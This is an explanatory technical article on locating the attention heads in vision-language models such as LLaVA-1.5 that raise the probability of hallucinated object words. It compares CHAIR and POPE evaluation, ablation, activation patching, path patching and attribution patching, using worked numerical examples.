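# Finding the attention heads that cause vision-language models to name objects that are not in the image

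## What is a hallucinated object, and how could an attention head cause one?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and generates text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. Sometimes the generated text names an object that is not in the image, an error researchers call object hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) described this error in the captioning systems of the time. For example, one system described a woman with a mobile phone as being on a bench when there was no bench in the image.

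In later work, researchers have looked for the parts of the network that produce the false word. Much of this work concerns attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier positions in a sequence to the current one. Researchers switch a head off (ablation), or replace its output with the output it produced in a different run (patching), and measure how much the probability of the false word falls.

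As a running example, suppose a photograph shows a city street with a woman, a bus, a fence, and a bicycle leaning against a tree, but no bench. The model writes, "A woman stands beside a bus on a city street. A bicycle leans against a tree, and behind it is a bench." The description is accurate until the word "bench." Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "bench" is a hallucinated object token, meaning a generated token that names an object absent from the image.

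### From the photograph to the next word

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, a model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. It takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, and produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each patch, or 576 in total. The connector, a small two-layer network, converts each vector to the length of the vectors that represent words. The model then joins the converted vectors to those of the user's instruction in one sequence, according to *Imp* (2024), a paper on multimodal models for mobile devices.

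From here on, the language model's layers process the 576 image tokens together with the text tokens. The image tokens are the model's only access to the photograph, so if the encoder lost the difference between a bench and a bicycle rack, no later part of the network can recover it.

The base language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, is Vicuna-7B, a text-only chat model. Vicuna is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). Liu and colleagues first trained the connector on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trained the connector and language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and replies. This second stage changed Vicuna's weights, but Vicuna had already learned to continue text without images.

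Vicuna-7B has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention module with 32 heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore had 1,024 heads to examine in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*.

A head works as follows. At every position in the sequence it multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value, each 128 numbers long. To decide how much to copy from position j to position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divides by the square root of 128, and normalises over all positions m from the first up to i:

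weight(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √128) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √128)

These are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix. For example, when the model has written "behind it is a" and is about to produce the next token, a head might put 0.6 of its weight on words such as "street" and "tree", 0.2 on the 576 image tokens combined, and the rest on other text. A head's text attention and image attention are the sums of its weights on text tokens and image tokens, respectively.

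A head's attention weights determine only where it copies information from. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates this from what the head copies, which depends on its value and output matrices. An attention map therefore doesn't show a head's effect on the output. A head can put nearly all its weight on the image without affecting whether the model says "bench", or put very little weight on one patch and considerably change the prediction for the next word.

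Elhage and colleagues also give the description of the network that most of the later work relies on. Each position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. The heads in a layer compute their outputs in parallel and add them to the sum, the MLP adds its own output, and the next layer takes the new sum as input. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but outputs are added in the same way in Vicuna because this is part of the architecture. It is harder to interpret what each head does in a deep network, since other heads and MLPs transform most of what a head adds before it reaches the output.

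After the last layer, the model takes the final sum at the last position, rescales it, and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose "bench" has a logit of 5.5, "fence" has 5.0, and every other token has a much lower logit. "Bench" gets a probability of about 62% and "fence" about 38%. If one head contributed 1.0 to the logit for "bench" and nothing to the logit for "fence", removing that contribution swaps the two percentages, and a model that always picks the most likely token now writes "fence". If the logits were 10 for "bench" and 5 for "fence", the same loss of 1.0 would lower the probability of "bench" only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

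A single head could therefore cause a hallucination by adding a vector to the running sum that favours a word for an absent object. That vector could come from the text generated so far. Captions that mention streets and trees often mention benches too, so a head that copies from "street" and "tree" could carry that association to the last position. Rohrbach and colleagues found signs of this in 2018. Hallucinated "dining tables" often followed the word "sitting", hallucinated sinks often followed "kitchen", and hallucinated objects appeared on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, late enough for earlier words to have prompted them. When they removed components from one captioning model step by step, the variants that hallucinated more made mistakes closer to what a text-only model would predict. However, those models were recurrent networks, a design that predates LLaVA, and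 the comparison covers only a few variants of one system. The vector could also come from the image, if a head accurately copies from a patch whose vector already resembles that of a bench.

### Who decides that the bench is not there

To study heads in bulk, researchers need thousands of object words already sorted into true and false. They nearly always get them from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked objects of 80 kinds and wrote captions. The sorting procedure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues devised. It reduces each word of the generated caption to the singular and maps it to one of the 80 kinds with a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person, with some care over compounds ("hot dog" must not count as a dog). It builds the list of objects really present from two sources, the annotators' object labels and whatever objects the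 human captions mention. Any object in the generated caption that is missing from the list counts as hallucinated. Two rates follow:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

In the street caption, "woman", "bus", "bicycle" and "bench" map to COCO categories, but "tree" and "street" do not. One of these four mentions is false, so CHAIRi is 25%, and the caption counts as one hallucinated caption in CHAIRs.

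The rates depend heavily on how much the model writes. Rohrbach and colleagues found a false object in 7.4% to 17.7% of the short captions of 2018. Yang and colleagues report 51.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B when it was asked to describe images in detail in up to 128 tokens. The higher rate is weak evidence that captioning got worse, because the captions were also longer. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ran the same model on the same 400 images, and CHAIRs rose from 28% with a 64-token limit to 51% with a 128-token limit. CHAIRi rose from 11% to 18%, so the extra mentions were less reliable than the early ones. A model that writes little scores well on both measures. *THRONE* (2024), a later hallucination benchmark, criticizes CHAIRi for this, since the measure doesn't count the objects a caption leaves out.

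CHAIR also misses invented objects outside its 80 kinds, so the caption would have passed if the model had invented a lamp post. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) calls the measure "significantly noisy" and shows captions with false details that CHAIR misses.

The opposite mistake, in which a model is marked wrong for naming an object that is in the image but that the annotators did not record, is more troublesome when searching for heads. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people re-annotated the 5,000 COCO validation images from scratch, the number of objects rose 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. The added objects were mostly small, partly hidden or crowded together. That figure overstates the problem for CHAIR, which only checks whether a kind of object is present, so an unlabelled twelfth pedestrian makes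 no difference if the other eleven are labelled. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) gives a more relevant figure. It rechecked 500 COCO images used in POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about objects, and found that 1.7% of the objects listed as absent were visible and another 4.3% were ambiguous. The annotators had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

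Even if only 1.7% of the objects labelled absent are really present, they can make up a much larger share of a model's apparent hallucinations, because a model tends to name what is there. Suppose 1,000 objects are listed as absent, 17 of them are really present, and a model says yes to 90% of present objects and 10% of absent ones. It will say yes to about 15 of the 17 and about 98 of the other 983, so about 13% of its apparent hallucinations would be correct answers. (90% is probably generous, since the objects that annotators overlook are hard to make out.) *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* examined 100 real responses that POPE had marked wrong and judged the official answer incorrect or disputable in about 20% of them, counting objects wrongly labelled present as well as those wrongly labelled absent. CHAIR should do somewhat better than POPE here, because it also draws on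 the human captions.

If the street scene did contain a bench, half hidden by the bus and unlabelled, a head that carries correct visual information about it to the output would raise the probability of "bench", and the experimenter would count that as a push towards hallucination. Averaging over many tokens reduces the effect of such cases but doesn't remove it, and they would tend to make heads that copy from the image look responsible for hallucination. The opposite labelling error also occurs, as Neuhaus and Hein judged 9.3% of the objects listed as present to be absent.

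It is less clear how much annotation errors matter in practice. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for decoding methods meant to reduce hallucination, deleted 10% and then 20% of the COCO annotations for 200 images, and the ranking of the methods did not change. One version of the test deleted small objects first. But when Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels in POPE, some of the best models dropped towards the bottom of the ranking. Both checks ranked whole systems, and a ranking of 1,024 heads, many of them with tiny effects, could well be more sensitive to these errors.

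### Correlation, effect and origin

"This head causes hallucination" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that a head's attention correlates with hallucination, and Sandhu and colleagues start by testing for this correlation. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 200 images and recorded how much attention weight each of the 1,024 heads put on the image at every object word. They then ranked the heads by how much that weight dropped when the object was not in the image. The weight can drop even if the head does not cause hallucination, because hallucinated objects come late in captions, when attention is spread over more text tokens.

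A stronger claim is that the head's output raises the probability of the false token. Testing this requires intervening on the head and measuring what changes. Sandhu and colleagues next ablated candidate heads one at a time, including some from outside the shortlist, and kept the 32 whose removal had the largest effect on the log probability of the hallucinated tokens. Attention alone is not enough to identify these heads, because a head may shift its attention at every false object yet have little effect on the output, or strongly raise the probability of "bench" with no visible change in its attention.

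The strongest claim is that the error originates in the head. Heads move information, so a head that delivers the wrong word may be passing on a mistake made elsewhere. Suppose the encoder turned the shadow under the tree into vectors that resemble a bench, and a head in layer 20 copied them to the last position. Ablating that head would make "bench" less likely, just as it would if the error had originated in the head. The same would happen if an MLP in layer 10 had added an association with park furniture at the word "tree" and the head had copied that. To show that the head is the origin, an experimenter would have to show that the vectors it copies from did not already favour the false object. Yang and colleagues describe heads as "responsible for hallucination", but they measure the fall in probability after setting a head's output to zero, which is evidence that the head has an effect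 but doesn't show where the error originated. Intervening on a head can still work well even if the head only relays the error.

All of this requires the model's weights. Researchers have to run the network on their own machines to record attention or overwrite one head's output during a computation, because a commercial model behind an interface returns only its text and perhaps a few token probabilities. The work has mostly stayed with models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), probably more because of the computation required than because of a lack of larger open models, since Neuhaus and Hein tested open models of up to 78 billion. Yang and colleagues scored 1,024 heads on captions of 1,500 images, which at one pass through the network per head and caption is about 1.5 million passes for a single model. Both models they studied, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, have 7 billion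 parameters and date from 2023.

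## How do ablation, patching and attribution measure one head's effect?

Yang and colleagues computed their scores by repeating one measurement over 1.5 million passes. They took a caption the model had already written, removed one head, and checked how likely the false word was without it. Other methods replace the head's output with something else, trace only part of its influence, or estimate the result without removing anything. These methods measure somewhat different things, so a head can score high on one and near zero on another.

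### Reading the same caption again

Suppose a photograph shows a man beside a tree in a park, with no bench, and the model writes, "A man stands in a park. Next to him is a bench." If researchers removed a head and let the model write a new caption, the caption might begin differently and never reach a point where "bench" could come next. So they give the model the image, the instruction and its original caption up to "Next to him is a", and compare the probability of "bench" with and without the head. This is called teacher forcing, a term from training, where the model also continues text it is given.

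Teacher forcing is also cheap. A language model computes a prediction for the next token at every position of a text at once, so one pass per head covers every object word in the caption. Yang and colleagues average the results into an influence score. For a component c and a caption with m hallucinated tokens, it is

I(c) = (1/m) Σ [ P(y_t | image, instruction, y_<t) − P_without c(y_t | image, instruction, y_<t) ]

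where the sum runs over the hallucinated tokens y_t, and y_<t is the caption before each of them.

Here is an invented example for the park caption, with a vocabulary of three words:

| Next word | In the image? | Logit | Logit with one head ablated | Probability | Probability with one head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bench | no | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| tree | yes | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
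| man | yes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

There are at least three ways to express the head's effect. The probability of "bench" falls by about 0.22, which is the influence score. Its log probability, the kind of measure that Sandhu and colleagues used, falls by about 0.47. Its logit lead over "tree" falls by 0.9, from 0.5 to −0.4, because the logit of "bench" drops by 0.8 and that of "tree" rises by 0.1. "Man" becomes more probable although its logit hasn't changed, because the logit of "bench" has fallen. By all three measures this is a driving head, meaning that removing or replacing it lowers the score of the hallucinated answer. Removing or replacing a resisting head raises that score. Over many heads and captions, however, the choice of measure can change which heads rank highest.

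In this example the ablated model would write "tree", which is in the image. If the lost probability had gone to "fountain" instead, the model would have replaced one false object with another, and the head's score would have been the same. The score is also weak evidence about the rest of the caption, since the ablated model might mention a bench two sentences later. Researchers have to let the model write freely to find out whether it hallucinates less.

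A head can also score high because it supports nouns in general. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues calculate the same average for correct object words and subtract it:

contrastive influence score = I(head, hallucinated words) − I(head, correct words)

They called the heads with the highest values "hallucination heads". The subtraction works less well if the model is more confident about correct objects than about false ones. Suppose correct words have a probability of 0.95 and false ones 0.60, and a head adds 0.5 to each word's logit lead over a single rival. Removing the head lowers the correct word's probability by 0.03 and the false word's by 0.12, so the head gets a contrastive score of 0.09 even though it supports both words equally.

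### Zeros and averages

The simplest way to remove a head is zero ablation, where researchers set its output to zero and recompute everything after it. They then measure how much less likely the word becomes when the head adds nothing to the running sum.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which the model may never do by itself. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so the head always copies something. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early text-only model, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant. In their experiments, zero ablation gave noisy results. If a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the picture shows, setting its output to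 zero could make "bench" less likely only because the later layers receive a sum unlike any they had in training. The drop would then not show that the head specifically promotes the word "bench".

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, in which the head's average output over N reference inputs takes the place of its actual output:

replacement = (1/N) Σ output of the head on reference input n

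Replacing a head's output with its average over a set of reference inputs removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever they have in common, so the result depends on which inputs are averaged. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model can use the repetition of "John" to find the right answer, "Mary". Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over sentences of the same kind would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice. For captions, an average over street and park scenes would keep much of a head's general push towards "bench", so a study that used it could miss the head. An average over all kinds of photographs would remove more of that push.

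Wang and colleagues also averaged only over sentences built from the same template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role. Free captions have no templates, so researchers could average over all positions in the captions or only over those just before a noun. The two averages may rank the heads differently.

An average of realistic outputs need not be realistic either. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count both zeros and means among values that a model never produces. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation. Yang and colleagues used zeros for their main results and means as a check.

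### Borrowing the output from another run

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a real run on a different input instead of inventing one. For example, the two inputs could be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three passes.

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the output of every head.
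2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence and record the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one, recompute everything after it, and record the logits again.

With L for whatever measure the researchers have chosen, such as the logit lead of "Paris" over "Rome", the head's effect is

effect = L(second input, with the head's output from the first input) − L(second input)

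If "Paris" gains, the head carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers repeat the third pass for every head they want to test.

Patching gives more control than ablation over which information changes. When the model reads "The Colosseum is in", its internal vectors represent that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that a place name should follow. Ablating a head disturbs all of this at once. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language.

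The same control limits what patching can find, because a head that does the same thing on both inputs scores zero, however important it is. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that process the person's identity, but not those that make the model answer with a country.

The choice of comparison input can change which heads patching detects. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the sentences about Mary and John, where Wang and colleagues had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of "John", patching detected one of the three heads. When they kept the model and task the same but instead changed "Mary" and the first mention of "John", nearly all versions of patching detected all three.

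### What to compare a hallucination with

It is hard to choose a comparison input for a free caption. Researchers want an input, usually called the clean input, that is otherwise the same but on which the model does not say "bench". In the landmark example they can swap the words that produce the answer, but the park caption has nothing comparable to swap because the photograph contains no bench and the instruction does not mention one.

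Researchers could compare the original photograph with one that does have a bench, but "bench" would be correct for the second photograph. Patching between them would find heads that carry visual evidence of benches, and could miss a head that supplies the word without any evidence. Blanking out the photograph would also remove the man and the tree. Changing "park" to "kitchen" in the caption would contradict the photograph and might just lead the model to name a sink that is not there.

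Another option is to add random noise to the photograph, but Zhang and Nanda's results for text are a reason for caution. The name mover heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the vector of a name, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When they swapped in a different name instead, the heads' attention stayed as focused as before. Under noise, two of their three measures also marked as harmful a head that earlier evidence had shown to help with the task. Image noise may not have the same effect, but if it does, a study could mistake a head that drives hallucination for one that resists it.

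This is probably a large part of why caption studies rely on ablation. The problem is much easier when the false object comes from the prompt. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of questions about the same image, one with a false premise and one without. For the park photograph, such a pair could be "The man is standing next to a bench. What is he standing next to?" and "What is the man standing next to?" The second question supplies the clean run. Because the image is the same in both, patching can trace only the false premise.

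Jiang and colleagues measure how strongly the model favours the false answer over the true one, each a single token:

L = log P(bench) − log P(tree)

This equals the logit lead, because the sum in the softmax is the same for both words and cancels. A head's importance score is the fall in L when its output from the clean run replaces its output in the run with the false premise:

score = L(false premise) − L(false premise, with the head's output from the clean run)

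If patching a head changed the logits as in the table above, its score would be 0.9. Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores over 256 questions and called heads with positive scores "driving" and those with negative scores "resisting". They took the activations before the model began writing its answer, so they had no caption to hold fixed.

The pair has limitations. In models such as LLaVA-1.5, the image comes before the question and each position can copy only from earlier ones, so every head's output at the image positions is identical in both runs. If the model had already mistaken a shadow for a bench at those positions, patching them would change nothing. When the questions differ in length, as the two above do, their positions don't match. Researchers can avoid this problem by patching only the last position, but they then miss the effects of heads at earlier words. Repeating a false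 statement from the prompt may also be a different kind of error from inventing a bench unprompted, and it may involve different heads.

The direction of patching matters too. Jiang and colleagues inserted outputs from the clean run into the run with the false premise. The reverse is also possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose two heads both copy "bench" from the premise and either is enough to produce the false answer. Replacing one head's output with its clean output changes little, because the other head still copies the word, so testing each head this way misses both. Inserting either head's output from the false-premise run into the clean run makes "bench" more likely, which reveals both heads. If the model instead needs both heads together, replacing either one weakens the false answer, while inserting only one does nothing. An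 experiment in one direction can therefore miss heads that the other would find, and so can any study that ablates heads one at a time.

### Direct effects and effects through later layers

Ablation and activation patching measure a head's total effect, including everything that later heads and MLPs do differently because of it. Later heads sometimes compensate for a missing one, in which case the total understates what the head normally contributes. Direct logit attribution isolates the part that the head adds to the output itself, and it doesn't require replacing anything. Because the final running sum is a plain total, researchers can take one head's output at the last position and multiply it by the vector for "bench" in the matrix that produces the logits:

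direct contribution to "bench" = (output of the head · vector for "bench") / s

Here s is the factor by which the model rescales the final sum. Using the "bench" vector minus the "tree" vector gives the contribution to the logit lead. Wang and colleagues left out the rescaling and report that approximating it gave similar results.

Suppose the head in the park example directly adds 0.5 to the logit of "bench". Ablating it lowered that logit by 0.8, so roughly 0.3 must have come through later layers, perhaps from an MLP that raised the logit further in response to the head's output. The split is approximate because removing the head also changes s.

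For some heads, nearly the whole effect is indirect. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, one group of heads reduces the name movers' attention to "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" instead. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring this group's outputs was enough to recover the model's entire preference for the right name, yet the heads with large direct effects were all in other groups. Similarly, a head in LLaVA that made a later head attend to the word "park" instead of the tree could be important for a hallucination but have a direct contribution near zero. The same is true of a head that acts at an earlier word, since direct attribution covers only the last position.

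Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the routes through which a head affects the logits. Researchers can use it to measure the head's direct effect, excluding any effect that passes through other heads.

1. Run the model on the original input and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the comparison input and save the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original input with the chosen head's output from step 2, while holding every other head at its output from step 1. The MLPs recompute as usual.

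The change in the logits then includes the head's direct effect and its effect through the MLPs, but not its effect through other heads. To test whether one head affects another head's query, researchers record the second head's query from step 3. They then rerun the original input, replacing only that query with the recorded one and recomputing everything after it.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Researchers state which routes they believe matter, feed all the others from a comparison input, and measure how much the output changes. The team used this to study how a small model, with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, predicts that a repeated word will be followed by whatever followed it last time. Even for this simple behaviour, their first account of the routes explained only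 28% of the effect, and a revised one 49%. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so a complete account of the routes behind one hallucinated bench is probably a long way off.

Jiang and colleagues call their method "path patching", but their formula replaces a head's whole activation and doesn't restrict which routes the change can take through the model. By this report's definitions, their method is activation patching and their scores are total effects.

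### Estimating all the heads at once

The methods differ enormously in cost. These are the passes needed to score all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B on one input:

| Method | Passes through the network |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 1,025 forward |
| Mean ablation | 1,025 forward, plus one for each reference input (once for the whole study) |
| Activation patching | 1,026 forward |
| Path patching to the logits | 1,026 forward |
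| Path patching to another head's query | up to 2,050 forward |
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward and 1 backward |

One way to save computation is to use fewer images. Yang and colleagues found that 500 images gave almost the same ranking of heads as 1,000, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in a blog post, saves far more. It estimates what activation patching would show from a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how fast the measure L changes as each number in the head's output changes. A backward pass yields the gradients for all heads together. The estimate for one head is

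estimated effect = (output in the comparison run − output in the original run) · gradient of L in the original run

This assumes that L keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the old output to the new one. In the park example, if the softmax is the only source of curvature, the gradient correctly predicts that the probability of "bench" will fall by 0.216. But suppose "bench" leads its only rival by 5 logits, and one head supplies the whole lead. The probability of "bench" is then 0.993, and small changes barely affect it, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.03. Removing the head actually lowers the probability to 0.5, a fall of 0.49.

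Measuring logits instead of probabilities avoids that problem, but the network contains other curved functions. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways in which attribution patching misses important components. First, when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query or key has almost no effect on the attention weights. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even though a large change could redirect its attention entirely. Second, a component's direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel, so that a modest error in estimating one of them hides the total effect. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the total is 0.2, but overstating the indirect effect by a quarter gives a total of zero.

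Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the size of these errors. Writing δ for the change in the head's output, they split the true effect into

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. They found that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the change. The curvature at the patched component itself was a poor guide to it.

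Zhang and Wang measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects in each task, and reported the average as a share of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size as the models in the hallucination studies, the error was 20% on the sentences with two names and 53% on recalling facts. Adding the second term, which requires another backward pass, reduced the error to 8% on the sentences with two names but only to 51% on recalling facts. It is unclear which task is more like naming an object in a picture, and Zhang and Wang tested only text models.

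Researchers can use attribution patching to make a shortlist of heads and then check those heads with real patching, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. The check removes heads that attribution patching overrated but cannot recover heads missing from the shortlist. Zhang and Wang found a head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it. They propose treating an estimate as suspect when the ratio of the second term to the first is above 0.3. In one model, this test flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

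The gradient method also works without a clean run, so researchers can use it on free captions. If they use zero as the replacement, the estimate for a head is minus its output times the gradient, and each caption needs one forward and one backward pass instead of 1,025 forward passes. However, the change δ is then the head's entire output, which will often be larger than the difference between its outputs on two similar inputs. The second term grows with the square of δ, so doubling δ quadruples that part of the error.

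## Which heads raise hallucinated objects when a model describes an image?

Yang and colleagues zero-ablated every component of the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, one at a time, which is slow but avoids the errors of gradient estimates. They gave the model 1,500 images from COCO's training set with the instruction "Please describe the image in detail." An object word in the captions counted as correct if it matched the image's labels and as hallucinated if it didn't. A component's influence score was the average fall in the probability of the hallucinated words when that component was ablated.

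### Attention modules and MLPs

Yang and colleagues first compared whole modules. On average, an attention module in LLaVA-1.5-7B had about 3.5 times as much influence on hallucination as an MLP, with half as many parameters. They concluded that hallucinations often stem from the model's attention to particular patterns and narrowed their search to attention heads.

An average over 32 modules can hide influential ones, though. Suppose one MLP has an influence of 0.30 and the other 31 have none, while every attention module has an influence of 0.033. The average is then 0.009 for MLPs and 0.033 for attention modules, a ratio of 3.5, even though one MLP is by far the most influential module. Scores can also be negative, so an MLP that promotes false objects and one that suppresses them cancel out in the average.

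Removing one module at a time also understates effects that several modules share, just as it does for heads. These module scores cover only hallucinated words, so an attention module that every object word depends on would score high even if it had no specific role in hallucination. The result is a reasonable motive for examining heads but weak evidence that MLPs are unimportant.

### Subtracting the effect on correct words

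Yang and colleagues ranked individual heads by the contrastive influence score, which is a head's influence on hallucinated object words minus its influence on correct ones. The subtraction is meant to keep heads that support all object words from ranking highest. The researchers report that the score without this subtraction worked less well for choosing which heads to edit.

Four invented heads show what the subtraction does:

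| Head | Average fall in hallucinated words | Average fall in correct words | Contrastive influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.012 | −0.007 |
| D | −0.001 | −0.008 | 0.007 |

Head A has the highest plain score, but it supports object words in general, so the subtraction rightly reduces its score to zero. Head B is the kind of head the search is meant to find.

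Head C is a driving head, but correct words depend on it even more than hallucinated ones do, so it lands at the bottom of the ranking, among what Yang and colleagues call "non-hallucination heads". Head D is a resisting head, but it ties with B because removing it raises the probability of correct words much more than that of hallucinated ones. A high contrastive score therefore doesn't guarantee that ablating the head would make the false word less likely. Heads like D may well be rare, but the score alone can't distinguish them from heads like B.

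The subtraction does help with the objects that COCO's annotators overlooked. Suppose 10% of the words in the hallucinated group name things that are really there, and that these words respond to ablation like any other correct word. Then

measured score = 0.9 · I(hallucinated) + 0.1 · I(correct) − I(correct) = 0.9 · true score

Every head's score shrinks by a tenth, so the ranking stays the same. With the plain score, however, heads that carry correct visual information could move up the ranking. The assumption is optimistic, because the model may rely on different heads to name small or half-hidden objects.

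A harder problem is that hallucinated objects tend to come later in a caption than correct ones. A head that copies from earlier words might have more influence later in the caption because there is more text to copy from. It would then get a positive contrastive score even if it had the same effect on correct and hallucinated objects at the same position. Comparing each hallucinated word with correct words at similar positions would remove this difference.

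### Where the heads are and how much each one does

The 20 heads with the highest contrastive influence scores, about 2% of all heads, are mostly in the middle and late layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yang and colleagues link this to earlier research which found that deeper layers in transformers handled more abstract and task-specific information.

However, the 20 heads with the lowest scores lie mostly in the same layers, so a head's depth is a poor guide to whether it favours false objects or true ones. Depth may only indicate where heads affect the two kinds of words differently. All later predictions probably depend on what early heads compute, so removing an early head would harm true and false words alike, and the subtraction would cancel most of the effect. If so, early heads could matter for hallucination and still have contrastive scores near zero.

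Single heads have small effects. The colour scale on Yang and colleagues' map of the 1,024 heads ends at 0.01, or one percentage point of probability. In a scatter plot of scores from the same model, the axis labels go only to 0.006. In the earlier street caption, "bench" had a probability of 62% and "fence" 38%. If removing a head lowered the probability of "bench" by one point, the model would still write "bench".

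A head with a small average influence could still have a much larger effect on particular words. If removing a head lowers the probability of one false word in 50 by 0.5 and doesn't affect the other 49, its average influence is 0.01, the same as that of a head whose removal lowers all 50 by 0.01. Removing the first head would prevent some hallucinations, while removing the second would rarely change what the model writes. Scores are also smaller because the effect on correct words is subtracted, so a head whose removal lowers false words by 0.03 and correct ones by 0.02 gets a score of 0.01.

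The combined effect of the top 20 heads is also hard to predict from their individual scores. If each head had a score of 0.01 and the effects added up, removing all 20 would lower the probability of false words by 20 percentage points more than that of correct words. But the effects may overlap or reinforce each other, so the sum is only a rough guide, and measuring the joint effect requires an experiment on the whole group.

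### Maps of five other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the search on MiniGPT-4, which has a different connector and passes only 32 image tokens to its language model, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5. The highest-scoring heads were again in the latter half of the network. Fewer heads stood out, so Yang and colleagues edited the top 10 instead of the top 20 in later experiments.

The agreement suggests that the position of these heads doesn't depend on how many image tokens the model reads. But the two models aren't independent cases, because this MiniGPT-4 is built on Llama-2-7B and LLaVA is built on Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2. The heads might lie in the same layers only because both models started from nearly the same weights. Comparing individual heads across the two maps would help test this, because a shared origin should often make the same heads rank highest in both.

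They also mapped four larger models:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | End of the colour scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.010 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 40 | 32 | 1,280 | 0.015 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 0.006 |
| Chameleon-30B | 48 | 64 | 3,072 | 0.010 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60 | 56 | 3,360 | 0.010 |

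The color scale differs between maps. The darkest blue represents 0.015 in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision but 0.006 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, so a head that looks prominent in the second model would look faint in the first. If the scales roughly follow the largest scores, the strongest individual heads don't get consistently weaker as models get larger.

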